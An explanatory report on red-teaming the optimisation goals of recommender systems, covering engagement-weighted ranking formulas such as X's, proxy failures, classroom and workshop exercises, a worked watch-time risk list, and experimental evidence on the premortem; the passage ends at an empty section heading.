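# Red-teaming the optimisation goals of consumer platforms

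## What an optimisation goal is and what a red team does

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video or the songs in a playlist. Its designers tune it to raise a measured quantity, such as minutes watched or comments written, which is called its optimisation goal, or objective. Red-teaming the goal means asking a group of people, before launch, to list every problem, risk or drawback that pursuing it could bring. The practice comes from military planning, where a red team challenges a plan and looks for what could go wrong. Few published accounts describe platforms doing this to their own goals. Most of the evidence on whether such exercises work comes from related subjects: group brainstorming, engineers' hazard analysis, and the premortem, in which people assume that a plan has already failed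 and write down the reasons.

### How a feed gets its order

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual design from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove content that breaks the platform's rules. A quick, rough selection then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions of them, to about 500 candidates. Ranking comes next, and this is where the goal enters. For each candidate, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it, hide it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the candidates by the total:

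score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of action i, and wᵢ is the weight the platform gives that action. A final step adjusts the top of the list so that no single author or news story fills the screen.

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, and engineers can check them against what users go on to do. The weights express how much the company wants each action to happen, so past behaviour cannot show which weights are correct. Staff may set the weights by hand. Thorburn and colleagues describe another method, in which staff pick one overriding measure, such as the share of users who keep coming back, and software chooses the weights that raise it most. A red team may therefore receive a proposed goal as a change to the formula or as a measure that the formula is meant to raise.

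Two invented posts show how much a single weight can matter. Post A is a neighbour's photographs of a finished garden. Post B is a complaint that gardeners waste the town's water. In this example, a predicted like always has a weight of 0.5, and only the weight on replies changes.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with reply weight 1 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: garden photographs | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.110 | 0.150 |
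| B: complaint about gardeners | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.055 | 0.175 |

The order flips once the reply weight passes 3.75. The posts, the reader and the predictions are the same in both columns.

The weights of 0.5 and 5 come from the code that the social network X published in August 2026, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walk through that code. The same file gives a weight of 20 to copying a post's link and −234 to reporting it. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Some readers therefore made a mistake when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to affect the order at all. If the model put the chance of this viewer reporting post B at one in 5,000, the report term would lower that post's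 score by about 0.047, to 0.128, and the garden post would rank first again.

X's full formula adds up about sixty such terms and then adjusts the sum. For example, posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep only three quarters of their score. Thorburn and colleagues note that platforms' formulas typically also include terms that are not based on user actions, which push down items such as low-quality news.

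The weights also change over time. X, then still Twitter, released an earlier version in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described as the first engagement formula published by any major platform. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a reply in that version counted for 27 times as much as a retweet, and a reply that the author answered for 75 times as much. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the commentator Mick on each new release of the code, put the like weight at 0.708 by December 2026. The weight on a predicted tap of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, in four separate changes. If a red team reviews the formula only once, before launch, its findings may be out of date within months.

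### The quantities that platforms pursue

Platforms choose the weights to serve a handful of headline goals. Watch time is the total time users spend playing videos. Engagement covers any interaction the platform can record, including likes, comments, shares and dwell time, which is the number of seconds a person spends looking at an item. Daily active use is the number of different people who open the service on a given day. Stickiness is how regularly users return, and product teams commonly calculate it as daily users divided by monthly users. A service with 100 million monthly users, 40 million of whom open it on a typical day, has a stickiness of 40 per cent, which means that the average user opens it on 12 days out of 30. Virality is how much users spread something to other users. One usual measure is the number of new people each existing user brings in, and growth sustains itself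 when that number is above one. Companies define stickiness and virality loosely, so a red team needs to know exactly how each is calculated.

All of these are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the designers want. Platforms use them partly because session length, engagement and return visits represent attention they can sell to advertisers, as the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, has explained. Social networks have a further motive, because their users also write the content. Mummalaneni et al. (2026) tie the long-run success of these platforms to getting people to read and write more on them.

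Engagement is also convenient to measure. A server logs every user's clicks instantly and at almost no cost, whereas finding out whether someone's evening was well spent means asking them. Platforms can rank by other signals, and *Ranking by engagement* (2023) lists an item's quality, its potential to offend, and the user's own answer to a question such as whether they want to see more of the same. It nonetheless describes the core of the ranking at most social platforms as a weighted average of predicted engagement rates.

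### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, although the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have reached the idea first. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) distinguishes four causes of this failure. His examples come from schools, science and sport, but each cause has a counterpart in recommender systems.

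One cause is the use of data that are convenient but unsuitable. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how early recommenders ranked items by how likely users were to click on them, which favoured catchy headlines over good articles. Users click before they see the article, so clicks can only measure the headline's appeal. Yahoo, Facebook and others began using dwell time as a signal that was harder to game.

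An imperfect correlation causes the most trouble at the extremes. Manheim points out that height correlates with skill at basketball, yet among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. A feed operates at this kind of extreme because it shows a user only the few highest-scoring items out of hundreds of candidates. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking picked for them. When the researchers instead ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, angry and partisan content fell, but echo chambers may have been reinforced, so this proxy may be flawed too. A newer study, reported in August by Bonk (2026) in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, also suggests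 that high predicted engagement is a poor guide to what is good for the reader.

Perverse incentives arise when people pursue a measure that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so starts awarding marks for questions. The students then ask more questions, many of them useless. The equivalent on X is a post written to attract replies. In the month the new code came out, trade press articles such as Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) were explaining how to work within X's system. By December, according to Mick, X had written labels for posts that push people to reply, and a labelled post was to get no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm from the public code that the penalty was live, but X evidently thought the problem worth countering.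 Pre-gaming means trying to imagine such moves before adopting a metric.

The remaining cause is a goal that is unclear or in conflict with itself. The music service Spotify has to satisfy both listeners and the artists who want to reach them, but a recommender left alone tends to direct most of the attention to a few stars. Stray and colleagues report that the company chose to define a playlist as "fair" if it mixes artists of different levels of popularity. Listening data could not have settled that choice, because it was between competing interests. Manheim says that a metric built on incompatible aims is often worse than none, and recommends structured discussion of the aims first.

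Some of these causes are easier to catch in advance than others. A group that reads a written goal can notice that people click before they read, or that artists and listeners want different things. Perverse incentives are harder to foresee, because the group has to imagine how strangers will respond to a rule that does not exist yet. The group may well suspect a gap between engagement and satisfaction, but it would need measurements to know how large the gap is.

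### Repair after the damage

Platforms have mostly dealt with such failures late. Stray and colleagues reviewed cases where companies had changed real recommenders to promote accuracy, diversity, well-being and similar values, and found a common routine. Designers notice a bad outcome and name it, as they did with clickbait. They then build a way to detect it, usually a classifier trained on human-labelled examples, and adjust the ranking to show less of it. This takes months, if not years, and Stray and colleagues call the practice "fundamentally reactive".

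Two of its criticisms bear on red-teaming. First, fixing problems one at a time can replace one problem with another that is harder to measure. For example, a platform that stops optimising for clicks and starts optimising for time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Second, a problem gets fixed only after somebody notices it, so the fixes go to the problems most visible to system designers and their social circles. The paper's remedy is to involve users in the initial design, which is similar in spirit to a red-team exercise, though the paper did not test such an exercise.

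The evidence here comes from public case studies, which probably make the industry look more reactive than it is, because a company that spotted a bad goal in a meeting and quietly dropped it would have left no case to study.

### From war games to the review of plans

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, the red team still represented an opponent, the Soviet Union.

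Intelligence failures widened the job of red teams. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973 caught Israel's analysts by surprise, Israeli intelligence created a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions. The US Department of Defense set up formal red teams after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth began to teach officers to question their own side's plans. These groups challenged their own side's reasoning, whether or not an enemy was involved.

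Current British doctrine distinguishes red teams from red cells. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as one that subjects an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge". A red cell adopts the viewpoint of an adversary or an important stakeholder, and the handbook warns that people often confuse the two. On a platform, a red cell might play a spammer or a fourteen-year-old who cannot sleep, while the red team would ask whether replies should have a weight of 5.

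The handbook defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to help someone reach a better-informed decision or a more robust product. Independence is difficult in practice because formal outside teams take time to assemble. The ministry's third edition therefore shifts its emphasis to a "red team mindset", a set of quick techniques that staff apply to their own everyday problems. This is quicker, but staff are then checking work they have a stake in. The handbook also suggests that red teaming could have improved the British analysis before the Iraq war, but this judgement was made in hindsight and isn't based on a comparison of plans with and without a red team.

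### Attacks on finished models

Computer security took up the term in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency formed teams to probe classified systems by acting as attackers. AI companies mainly adopted this version of red teaming. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and in 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic reported having people try to get harmful output from their models. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, members of the public competed for points by attacking models from eight developers.

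*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes what red-teaming usually involves, based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. Organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the model and test later ones. This requires a system that has already been built. According to the report, such public events let people evaluate a finished product but give them no say in shaping one still in development.

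Goal red-teaming starts from a sentence or formula that states the goal. When an attack on a chatbot succeeds, the tester has a transcript of the model doing something its makers did not want, and others can try the same prompt. When a team objects that giving replies a heavy weight in a recommender will favour posts that start quarrels, the objection is a prediction. Colleagues can dispute it, and nobody can confirm it by running the system for an afternoon. If the prediction is right, the recommender would still be doing exactly what its designers asked, and a more accurate model would favour those posts even more consistently.

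Older forms of red-teaming included both kinds of work. Singh and colleagues sort the established methods into three families: alternative analysis, which builds the best case for a rival interpretation; simulations, in which they include the premortem; and vulnerability probes. Prompting a model until it misbehaves is a vulnerability probe, while questioning a goal draws on the other two families. Practitioners disagree about which of these count as red-teaming. One interviewee from cybersecurity said, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models", and described the job as telling clients that they needed a risk assessment. Another reported that security specialists refuse to count work on fairness or ethics as red-teaming.

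Majumdar and colleagues favour the broader meaning. They argue that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, part of deciding whether a project should go ahead, and that AI companies have reduced it to finding flaws in individual models. They propose red-teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, what the project's backers want from it, which related problems it might create and how others could exploit it. The team also presses those in charge to answer "What does good look like?" and to state what the system must never do. It may also imagine that the system succeeds technically but fails socially, as a feed does when it reaches its engagement target but leaves its users worse off.

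Majumdar and colleagues base their case on history and an analogy with security work. They include no trial in which a review at inception caught problems that later testing missed, and they focus mainly on generative AI, so applying their case to recommenders is an extension. Their work is also not fully independent of Singh and colleagues' report, because the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit, was involved in both. Model testing has the advantage that a product manager will find a reproducible failure much harder to dismiss than a forecast. Majumdar and colleagues would keep model testing, and they want the two kinds of red-teaming to inform each other. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI, and that red-teaming is only for show without a process for acting on the findings.

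## How an exercise runs, from written goal to list of risks

The fullest published instructions for red-teaming a recommender's goal are in *How to Train Your Algorithm* (Johnson, 2026), a lesson plan for grades 9 to 12. The plan, written for MediaSmarts, a Canadian organisation that promotes digital media literacy, gives teachers the steps, timings and handouts. It contains no results from classrooms, so it shows how an exercise can run but not how many real risks a group would find.

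### The classroom protocol

Students begin by choosing an app they know and ranking five possible goals for it by how important each seems: watch time, engagement, stickiness, virality and daily active use. Johnson suggests working backwards from what the app shows. If it favours long videos over short ones, for instance, its makers are probably trying to raise watch time. The class then learns about inputs, meaning the information an app has about each user. Users know they are giving explicit inputs, such as likes, but may not know about implicit ones, such as how long they watched.

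The red-team exercise follows:

1. The class splits into pairs or small groups. Each group picks one of the five goals, or a sixth topic, the collection of implicit inputs.
2. For five minutes, the group writes down every problem, risk or drawback it can think of, as quickly as possible and without expanding on any of them.
3. The teacher adds a challenge. Once people who make videos learn what the app is optimised for, they will change their videos to game it. What effects might that have?
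4. The group writes for another three to five minutes.
5. All the groups share their results, and the class merges them into a master list for each goal.
6. The class goes through the master lists and tries to recall real cases in which a goal backfired.
7. Students reconsider their original ranking and think of other goals. In a final assignment, they design an algorithm of their own with at least three goals, ranked by weight, and at least three inputs, and they explain each choice.

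The writing takes eight to ten minutes in all. The challenge in step 3 is a form of pre-gaming, which shifts the group's attention from viewers to the people who supply the videos. Letting the group attack the inputs is also useful, because a harmless goal can still need intrusive data. For example, an app designed to recommend calming videos at bedtime has to work out when each user goes to bed.

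For step 6, Johnson supplies four examples in case the students cannot think of any. YouTube's pursuit of watch time led to longer and longer videos. Snapchat's pursuit of daily use had people spending an hour a day sending blank pictures to keep up their Streaks, which count the consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged snaps. Sites that pursued virality spread fake news more widely than true stories, and sites that pursued engagement recommended extreme and harassing posts over civil ones. The lesson gives no sources for these examples, so they work better as prompts than as evidence. If a well-known failure is missing from the master list, the group has found a gap, but its presence proves little because some of the students may have heard the story before.

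The lesson gives accuracy, civility and diversity as examples of other goals, without explaining whether "accuracy" means true videos or good predictions. It also doesn't have students red-team the goals they invent. A product team should red-team its own new goals because, as Stray and colleagues warned, fixing one problem can create another that is harder to measure.

MediaSmarts' online teacher's edition of *How to Train Your Algorithm* offers a version for one 75-minute period, another for two or three periods, and an extended unit. Only the extended unit includes red-teaming, so teachers who are short of time will probably skip the exercise.

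### How a loose definition misdirects the group

The lesson mistakenly defines daily active use as encouraging users to share the videos they watch with as many people as possible, repeating its definition of virality word for word. This mistake shows why the goal must be stated exactly. It also appears in MediaSmarts' online handout *Red-teaming Recommendations* and in the French edition, Johnson's *Comment entraîner votre algorithme* (2026).

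A group that trusted this definition would write about rumours, spam and chain messages. It would have no reason to think of people who open an app every day for fear of losing something, as in the Snapchat case. The class would then have two lists about virality and none about daily use. Other parts of the lesson use the right meaning. One hint, for example, links daily active use to the worry of missing things while away. A careful teacher could catch the mistake, but a student with only the handout probably could not.

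The teacher's instructions contain a second mistake. When the groups should start writing about their chosen goal, the instructions have them list the risks of "talking to chatbots as if they were real people". The line probably came from TELUS Wise's *Interacting with AI* (2024), a lesson for younger students that contains the same sentence. That lesson has a similar mistake, since its worksheet introduces an exercise on chatbots but then has students give the drawbacks of "using emotional appeals to persuade people". Company teams also reuse templates, which makes it easy to end up with the wrong target.

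Watch time causes a subtler problem because the lesson defines it in three ways. In the English handout for ranking goals, the aim is to make users watch for as long as possible. In the English red-team handout, it is to make them watch as much of each video as possible, and in the French red-team handout, it is to make them watch as many videos as possible. Three invented viewing sessions show how much the choice of definition matters.

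| Session | Total minutes | Average share of each video watched | Number of videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a 40-minute documentary | **20** | 50% | 1 |
| Four 3-minute songs, all to the end | 12 | **100%** | 4 |
| Thirty 1-minute clips, 10 seconds of each | 5 | 17% | **30** |

Each definition of "watch time" makes a different session count as the most successful and can be abused in different ways. Rewarding total minutes encourages padding, rewarding the share of a video watched favours short videos that hold back their ending, and rewarding the number of videos favours restless scrolling. Two groups could both red-team "watch time" correctly and still produce lists of risks with little in common.

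### A university version that starts with the design

The University of Toronto teaches the subject to third-year machine-learning students in a two-hour class, which Coyne and Grosse outline in *Recommender System Objectives*. Students discuss the technical strengths and weaknesses of optimising for clicks, screen time and other measures of engagement. They then evaluate several hypothetical recommenders and answer polls on whether their objections are about harm to others or manipulation. The 2021 homework, *Embedded Ethics Reflection*, was to write 250 to 300 words on one of three remedies: well-being metrics, more user control, or paying users for better data.

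Later versions of the class add an exercise that a product team could borrow. In the University of Toronto's slides for *Recommender System Objectives*, each student plays an intern in charge of Reddit's recommender. A billionaire has just bought the company, fired half the employees and demanded as much engagement and profit as possible. Students spend six to eight minutes listing at least three changes they would make to the algorithm, then judge the ethics of those changes at the end of the class. Kainth (2026) still used the exercise this summer in a lecture of the same name, with an empty second column beside the students' proposals.

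"Engagement" is abstract, so a specific proposal, such as notifying every user who has been away for six hours, gives students something definite to criticise. A red team could use both Johnson's challenge prompt, which is about how video makers would exploit the goal, and the Reddit exercise, which shows how the platform's own engineers would pursue it under pressure.

The Toronto slides also provide questions for the second half of the exercise. Students consider what good and bad consequences a design would have, for whom and when. They also ask whether the design would violate anyone's moral rights, which would be a strong reason to change it even if the overall consequences were good.

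An earlier version of the class spent more time on manipulation. Grosse, Coyne and colleagues' earlier slides for *Recommender System Objectives* present the philosopher Robert Noggle's theory that manipulation is an intentional attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. One such standard is to desire only what you judge you have reason to desire, so the slides describe creating an addiction as manipulation. The concept can cover cases that a list of harms might miss, such as a viewer who suffers no measurable damage but keeps watching when she would rather stop.

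The theory requires intent, however, and an engineer who raises watch time may not intend to give anyone a desire they would reject. A written risk list weakens that defence because staff can no longer say they did not foresee the effect, though foreseeing an effect is still different from intending it.

The Toronto class trains students in moral reasoning and doesn't merge their objections into a single list. Johnson's lesson is the better model for collecting many risks quickly, while the Toronto questions are better for working out what is wrong with each one.

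### What companies and broadcasters have published

No platform or public broadcaster appears to have published a complete exercise of this kind, with the proposed recommender goal, the questions put to the group and the resulting list of risks. The closest company material is *User Needs*, a chapter of the guidebook for product teams from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR). *User Needs* covers the "reward function", the formula that defines success and failure for an AI system. It recommends that design, product and engineering staff write this formula together and discuss its possible consequences.

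Google PAIR suggests that the team imagine the formula perfectly optimised and ask what would happen to users, to their friends and family, and to society. A search engine that always took people to the best page would pass this test, but a product that held people's attention all day might not benefit them in the long run. The question suits recommenders well because it assumes perfect optimisation, so the team cannot reply that a better model will solve the problem.

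The guidebook's main example is an invented app for runners, so readers don't learn what a Google team found when it asked this question about a real feed. Google PAIR concedes that a team that completes every exercise "probably won't uncover every potential pitfall upfront", and recommends regular checks after launch.

The BBC has described its work in more useful detail than any other broadcaster. *Recommenders With Values* explains that its staff have no clearly defined optimisation function, because public-service values such as impartiality are hard to measure. They rely on cooperation between data scientists, editors and product managers. Colleagues use an internal web tool to rate individual recommendations on a qualitative scale and add comments. Data scientists then re-rank or remove items to avoid harmful associations and legal trouble. The staff are reviewing what a recommender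 produces, often at the prototype stage, and not the goal behind it.

Several workshops have debated the aims of recommenders in general. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* came out of a September 2020 meeting of 40 people, including researchers, journalists and product managers from platforms. At a media-industry workshop run by AI4Media (2023), participants discussed what recommenders should optimise for and how to include the audience's voice. Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* discusses a day-long, off-the-record meeting with people from eight platforms, which led to about 20 propositions on what the industry knows about ranking. Participants shared knowledge that a red team could use, but none of the meetings was designed to attack one company's proposed goal.

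Companies may well run such exercises in private. The BBC paper quotes an earlier paper's remark that there is "little public documentation" of how values get into large recommenders, and a company is unlikely to publish a candid list of its product's dangers.

### What a product team would add

A product team could follow Johnson's steps, but it would need to describe the goal more exactly than a one-line definition does, and one page is enough for that. The example below is for an invented video app.

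| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signals | Whether the viewer starts a recommended video, and how many minutes it plays, including autoplay |
| Weights | Score = predicted chance of starting × predicted minutes if started. Staff will judge the change by average minutes per user per day |
| Affected groups | Viewers aged 13 and over, their families, video makers, people who appear in videos, advertisers |
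| Time horizon | A four-week trial, then at least a year of use |
| Intended benefit | Viewers find more videos that they are glad to have watched |

The entry for weights contains both a formula and a yardstick because the two often differ. Kainth notes that companies use engagement to evaluate changes to a recommender but that, as far as he knows, the machine-learning model does not optimise engagement directly. A group that saw only one would miss problems in the other.

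The time horizon matters because some harms take a long time to appear. Google PAIR's worksheet *User Needs + Defining Success* has teams ask whether a metric describes success on day 1,000 as well as on day 1, and how it might hurt some users. The intended benefit gives the group a standard for judging a prediction such as "people will watch for longer", which otherwise just describes the goal. The group can then ask whether people will be glad they watched for longer.

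The page also needs a date and an owner. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes "living documents" that track what a system is optimising for and the assumptions behind that choice. One of its examples is a film recommender. A living document would suit a formula like X's, whose weights keep changing.

Two people should stay out of the brainstorming, including a facilitator who prepares the page, keeps time and prevents debate while others are writing. Google PAIR's *Workshop Facilitator’s Guide*, written for broader two-day workshops on AI products, recommends about 30 minutes of reading beforehand and groups of no more than five. Before the writing starts, the facilitator should ask someone to explain the goal in their own words. This takes a minute and would have exposed both mistakes in the lesson.

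The facilitator can also keep a short list of known risks in reserve. TELUS Wise gives teachers five to mention if no student has raised them, including that chatbots can give bad advice and make people lonelier over time. The facilitator should withhold the list until the group has finished, then mark which of the recorded risks came from it.

The other person is a note-taker, who records each risk in the words of whoever raised it and merges duplicates later, which takes judgement. "People will stay up late" and "autoplay at 2 a.m." describe the same problem. "Children will be tired at school" overlaps with both, but it mentions a group that may need separate protection, so the note-taker should keep it visible. These roles come from general workshop practice, and no trial has tested them on recommender goals.

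### A watch-time goal, worked through

The following list is an illustration, written for the invented app above, and does not come from a real session.

Suppose the app has two videos to rank for one viewer. A three-minute guide to fixing a tap has a 40 per cent chance of being started and would hold the viewer for 2.5 minutes, so it scores 1.0. A 40-minute documentary has a 10 per cent chance but would hold the viewer for 15 minutes, so it scores 1.5 and ranks higher. After the gaming prompt, somebody points out that the guide's maker will stretch it to eight minutes and put the answer near the end. If 35 per cent of such viewers start the longer guide and stay for six minutes on average, it scores 2.1 and beats the documentary, even though viewers wait longer for the same answer.

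The group's merged list might look like this:

| Who bears it | Risk | How the goal could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | Lost sleep | A minute at 2 a.m. counts as much as a minute at 7 p.m. |
| Viewer | Slower answers | A padded guide outscores a brief one |
| Viewer | A narrower feed | The model predicts long viewing for subjects the viewer already watches, and recommends more of them |
| Creator | Smaller audiences for short work | A two-minute film can earn at most two minutes per play |
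| Creator | Pressure to make videos they do not believe in | Their income depends on holding people for longer |
| Third party | Public humiliation | Viewers watch a stranger's breakdown to the end, though the stranger never agreed to appear |
| Third party | Less time with the viewer | Extra viewing displaces evenings with children, partners or friends |
| Society | Wider spread of gripping falsehoods | An hour-long conspiracy film outscores a three-minute correction |
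| Society | Less notice for public information | A flood warning has to be short to be useful |
| Company | False success | Autoplay adds minutes in empty rooms, and advertisers pay for them |
| Company | Delayed departures | Viewers who regret their evenings leave after the four-week trial ends |

Sorting the risks by who bears them shows whom the team has overlooked. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed the literature on the ethics of recommender systems and found that user-centred approaches neglected the interests of everyone except the person receiving the recommendation. A product team is likely to overlook the same people, because the app's logs record what viewers do and contain nothing about the stranger in the clip or the viewer's children. If the third-party rows are empty after the first round, the facilitator can ask the team to spend a few more minutes on them.

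Other sources support some of the entries. In Surge AI's *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022), a former employee of YouTube, Facebook and Twitter recalls that optimising for watch time at YouTube led to longer videos for their own sake. Kainth reports that when Facebook optimised for time spent, its feed favoured professional content over ordinary people's posts, which suggests another risk for small creators. According to MediaSmarts' description, the video that accompanies Johnson's lesson mentions that many creators report making what they think algorithms will recommend instead of what they want to make.

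On the narrowing feed, *Influencers Ideology and Impact* (2026), from the Australian regulator eSafety, describes a loop in which watch time and other signals lead to more of the same content. It adds that repeated exposure can influence attitudes and behaviour, usually gradually. All of this evidence is testimony or general explanation, and does not measure how large the effect would be in this app. The remaining entries are hypotheses.

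Comparing the list with known failures also adds a twelfth risk. The same former employee recalls that watch time at YouTube led to clicks on videos with racy thumbnails. Nobody in the imaginary group thought of thumbnails, perhaps because the phrase "watch time" made them think about what happens after a video starts. The formula multiplies minutes by the chance that a viewer starts the video, so a misleading or sexualised thumbnail can raise a video's score if viewers don't leave at once.

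The last step is to propose a different goal and put it through the same exercise. The team might decide to count only the minutes that viewers say were well spent when surveyed the next day. The padded guide and the videos playing in empty rooms would probably lose their advantage. But few people answer surveys, video makers would start asking for good ratings, and some viewers would give a good rating to a lecture they had slept through half of. The stranger in the humiliating clip might be no better off, because the new goal still counts only the viewer's experience.

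## How the wording of the question changes what people find

The watch-time list above could have come from asking a group to name every problem, risk or drawback. A facilitator could also run a premortem, telling the group that the app has already failed and asking them to explain why. In pre-gaming, everyone would play a video maker trying to increase watch time. A fourth method is to go through the written goal with a fixed set of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", as safety engineers do with the design of a chemical plant.

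Psychologists and engineers have tested the premortem in experiments with project plans, an epidemic plan and sports predictions, but not with recommender goals. The case for the other methods rests on argument and experience. This section compares the methods using the same invented video app, whose staff judge success by average minutes per user per day.

### "What could go wrong?"

The open question needs no preparation. A team working on the video app would probably answer with addiction, clickbait and misinformation within a minute, because newspapers have written about them for years. These problems belong on the list, but the staff already know about them, and an engineer can't tell from a single word such as "addiction" which part of the formula to change.

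People may also keep quiet about problems they have noticed. McDermott (2023) describes a 2022 class taught by Gary Klein, the psychologist who created the premortem. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and invited questions or comments, but nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up. Several people had spotted things that could have made the class harder to follow, and McDermott had noticed the odd order of events but assumed that Klein had a reason for it. This is only an anecdote, and students have more reason than most people to defer to their teacher, but a product team reviewing a senior executive's proposed goal is in much the same position.

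### The premortem

Klein's solution is to make criticism the task. *The premortem*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets out the procedure that he published in 2007:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down, alone, every reason for the failure they can think of, especially those they would normally leave out for the sake of politeness or office politics.
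4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and the turns continue until the group has recorded them all.
5. The manager goes through the list to find ways of strengthening the plan.

In the version of the premortem McDermott recommends, the leader looks into a crystal ball that shows the project failed but not why. People then spend two minutes writing down reasons, which have to be more specific than "budget" or "management". EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), guidance from a group of contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy, uses a gloomier scenario, in which the failure is so bad that colleagues avoid eye contact when they pass in the street. It allows up to 20 minutes for silent writing.

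One of Klein's cases, retold in *The premortem*, involved software for people who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. A shortcut already existed, but the developers had been reluctant to mention it. Klein also argues that when people worry about a plan in the ordinary way, even those who are not shy still assume that it will work, and this limits what they look for.

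Projects usually fail by running late, overspending or not working, so an ordinary premortem on the video app might produce answers about the launch, such as "the model was late" or "a rival copied us". But a bad goal can do the most harm when the team reaches it, so when a team runs a premortem on a goal, the announcement should include the success: "It is two years from now. Minutes per user have risen by a quarter, as planned, and the company has just dropped the goal in embarrassment. What happened?"

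The answers to that question would probably be short stories. Perhaps the four-week trial ran during the summer holidays, when teenagers had time to spare, and nobody repeated it in term time. Perhaps an auditor found that nobody was watching for a fifth of the minutes played, and the advertisers wanted their money back. Or perhaps a newspaper obtained the company's own figures on how many 13-year-olds were watching at 2 a.m. The open question might also have produced "children's sleep", but in the newspaper story the company had the figures and did not act on them, which gives the team something to monitor.

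### What the experiments measured

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Advocates of the premortem often quote this figure, but *The premortem* points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Klein's 2007 article nevertheless credited the exercise with making people 30 per cent better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

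The experiment does not support the word "correctly". Someone might list ten reasons under one wording and thirteen under the other, with only four sound reasons each time. The count would rise by 30 per cent, but the person would be no better at finding real problems. The overstatement has spread into guidance for contractors at nuclear sites, in which EFCOG cites Klein's article for a claim that the technique increased "the ability to identify risks by up to 30%".

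Klein later helped test the method in a study by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 university students judged a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had already failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students came up with solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The researchers credited both the certainty of the failure and the focus on reasons for it.

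Lower confidence is useful if a team is too sure of itself, but it isn't evidence that the team has found the plan's real weaknesses. A method that made people gloomy about a good plan would also lower their confidence.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, tested whether the imagined future has to be a bad one. Their 53 students read an email from a university's IT department that gave everyone five days to change their password after a possible security breach. Some students imagined that this plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed from the control group, losing more confidence in the plan. So picturing the future was not enough by itself to lower confidence. But no group was simply asked "why might this fail?", so the experiment can't show how much treating failure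 as certain adds to that question.

The best evidence on the quality of the risks comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016). They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had relied on a contact fuse. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method had produced them. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

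The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at naming the "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic events that people had missed in the real project on which the scenario was based. This last measure is unusually valuable because it compares the teams' lists with real events. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports more modestly that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that some comparisons showed no clear advantage.

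Gallop and colleagues compared two whole methods, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question's wording. In a premortem, people also write silently and share in turn, while in ordinary brainstorming, as EFCOG complains, the most vocal people tend to dominate. Some of the benefit may have come from the silent writing, which a facilitator could use with any question.

### When the premortem adds little

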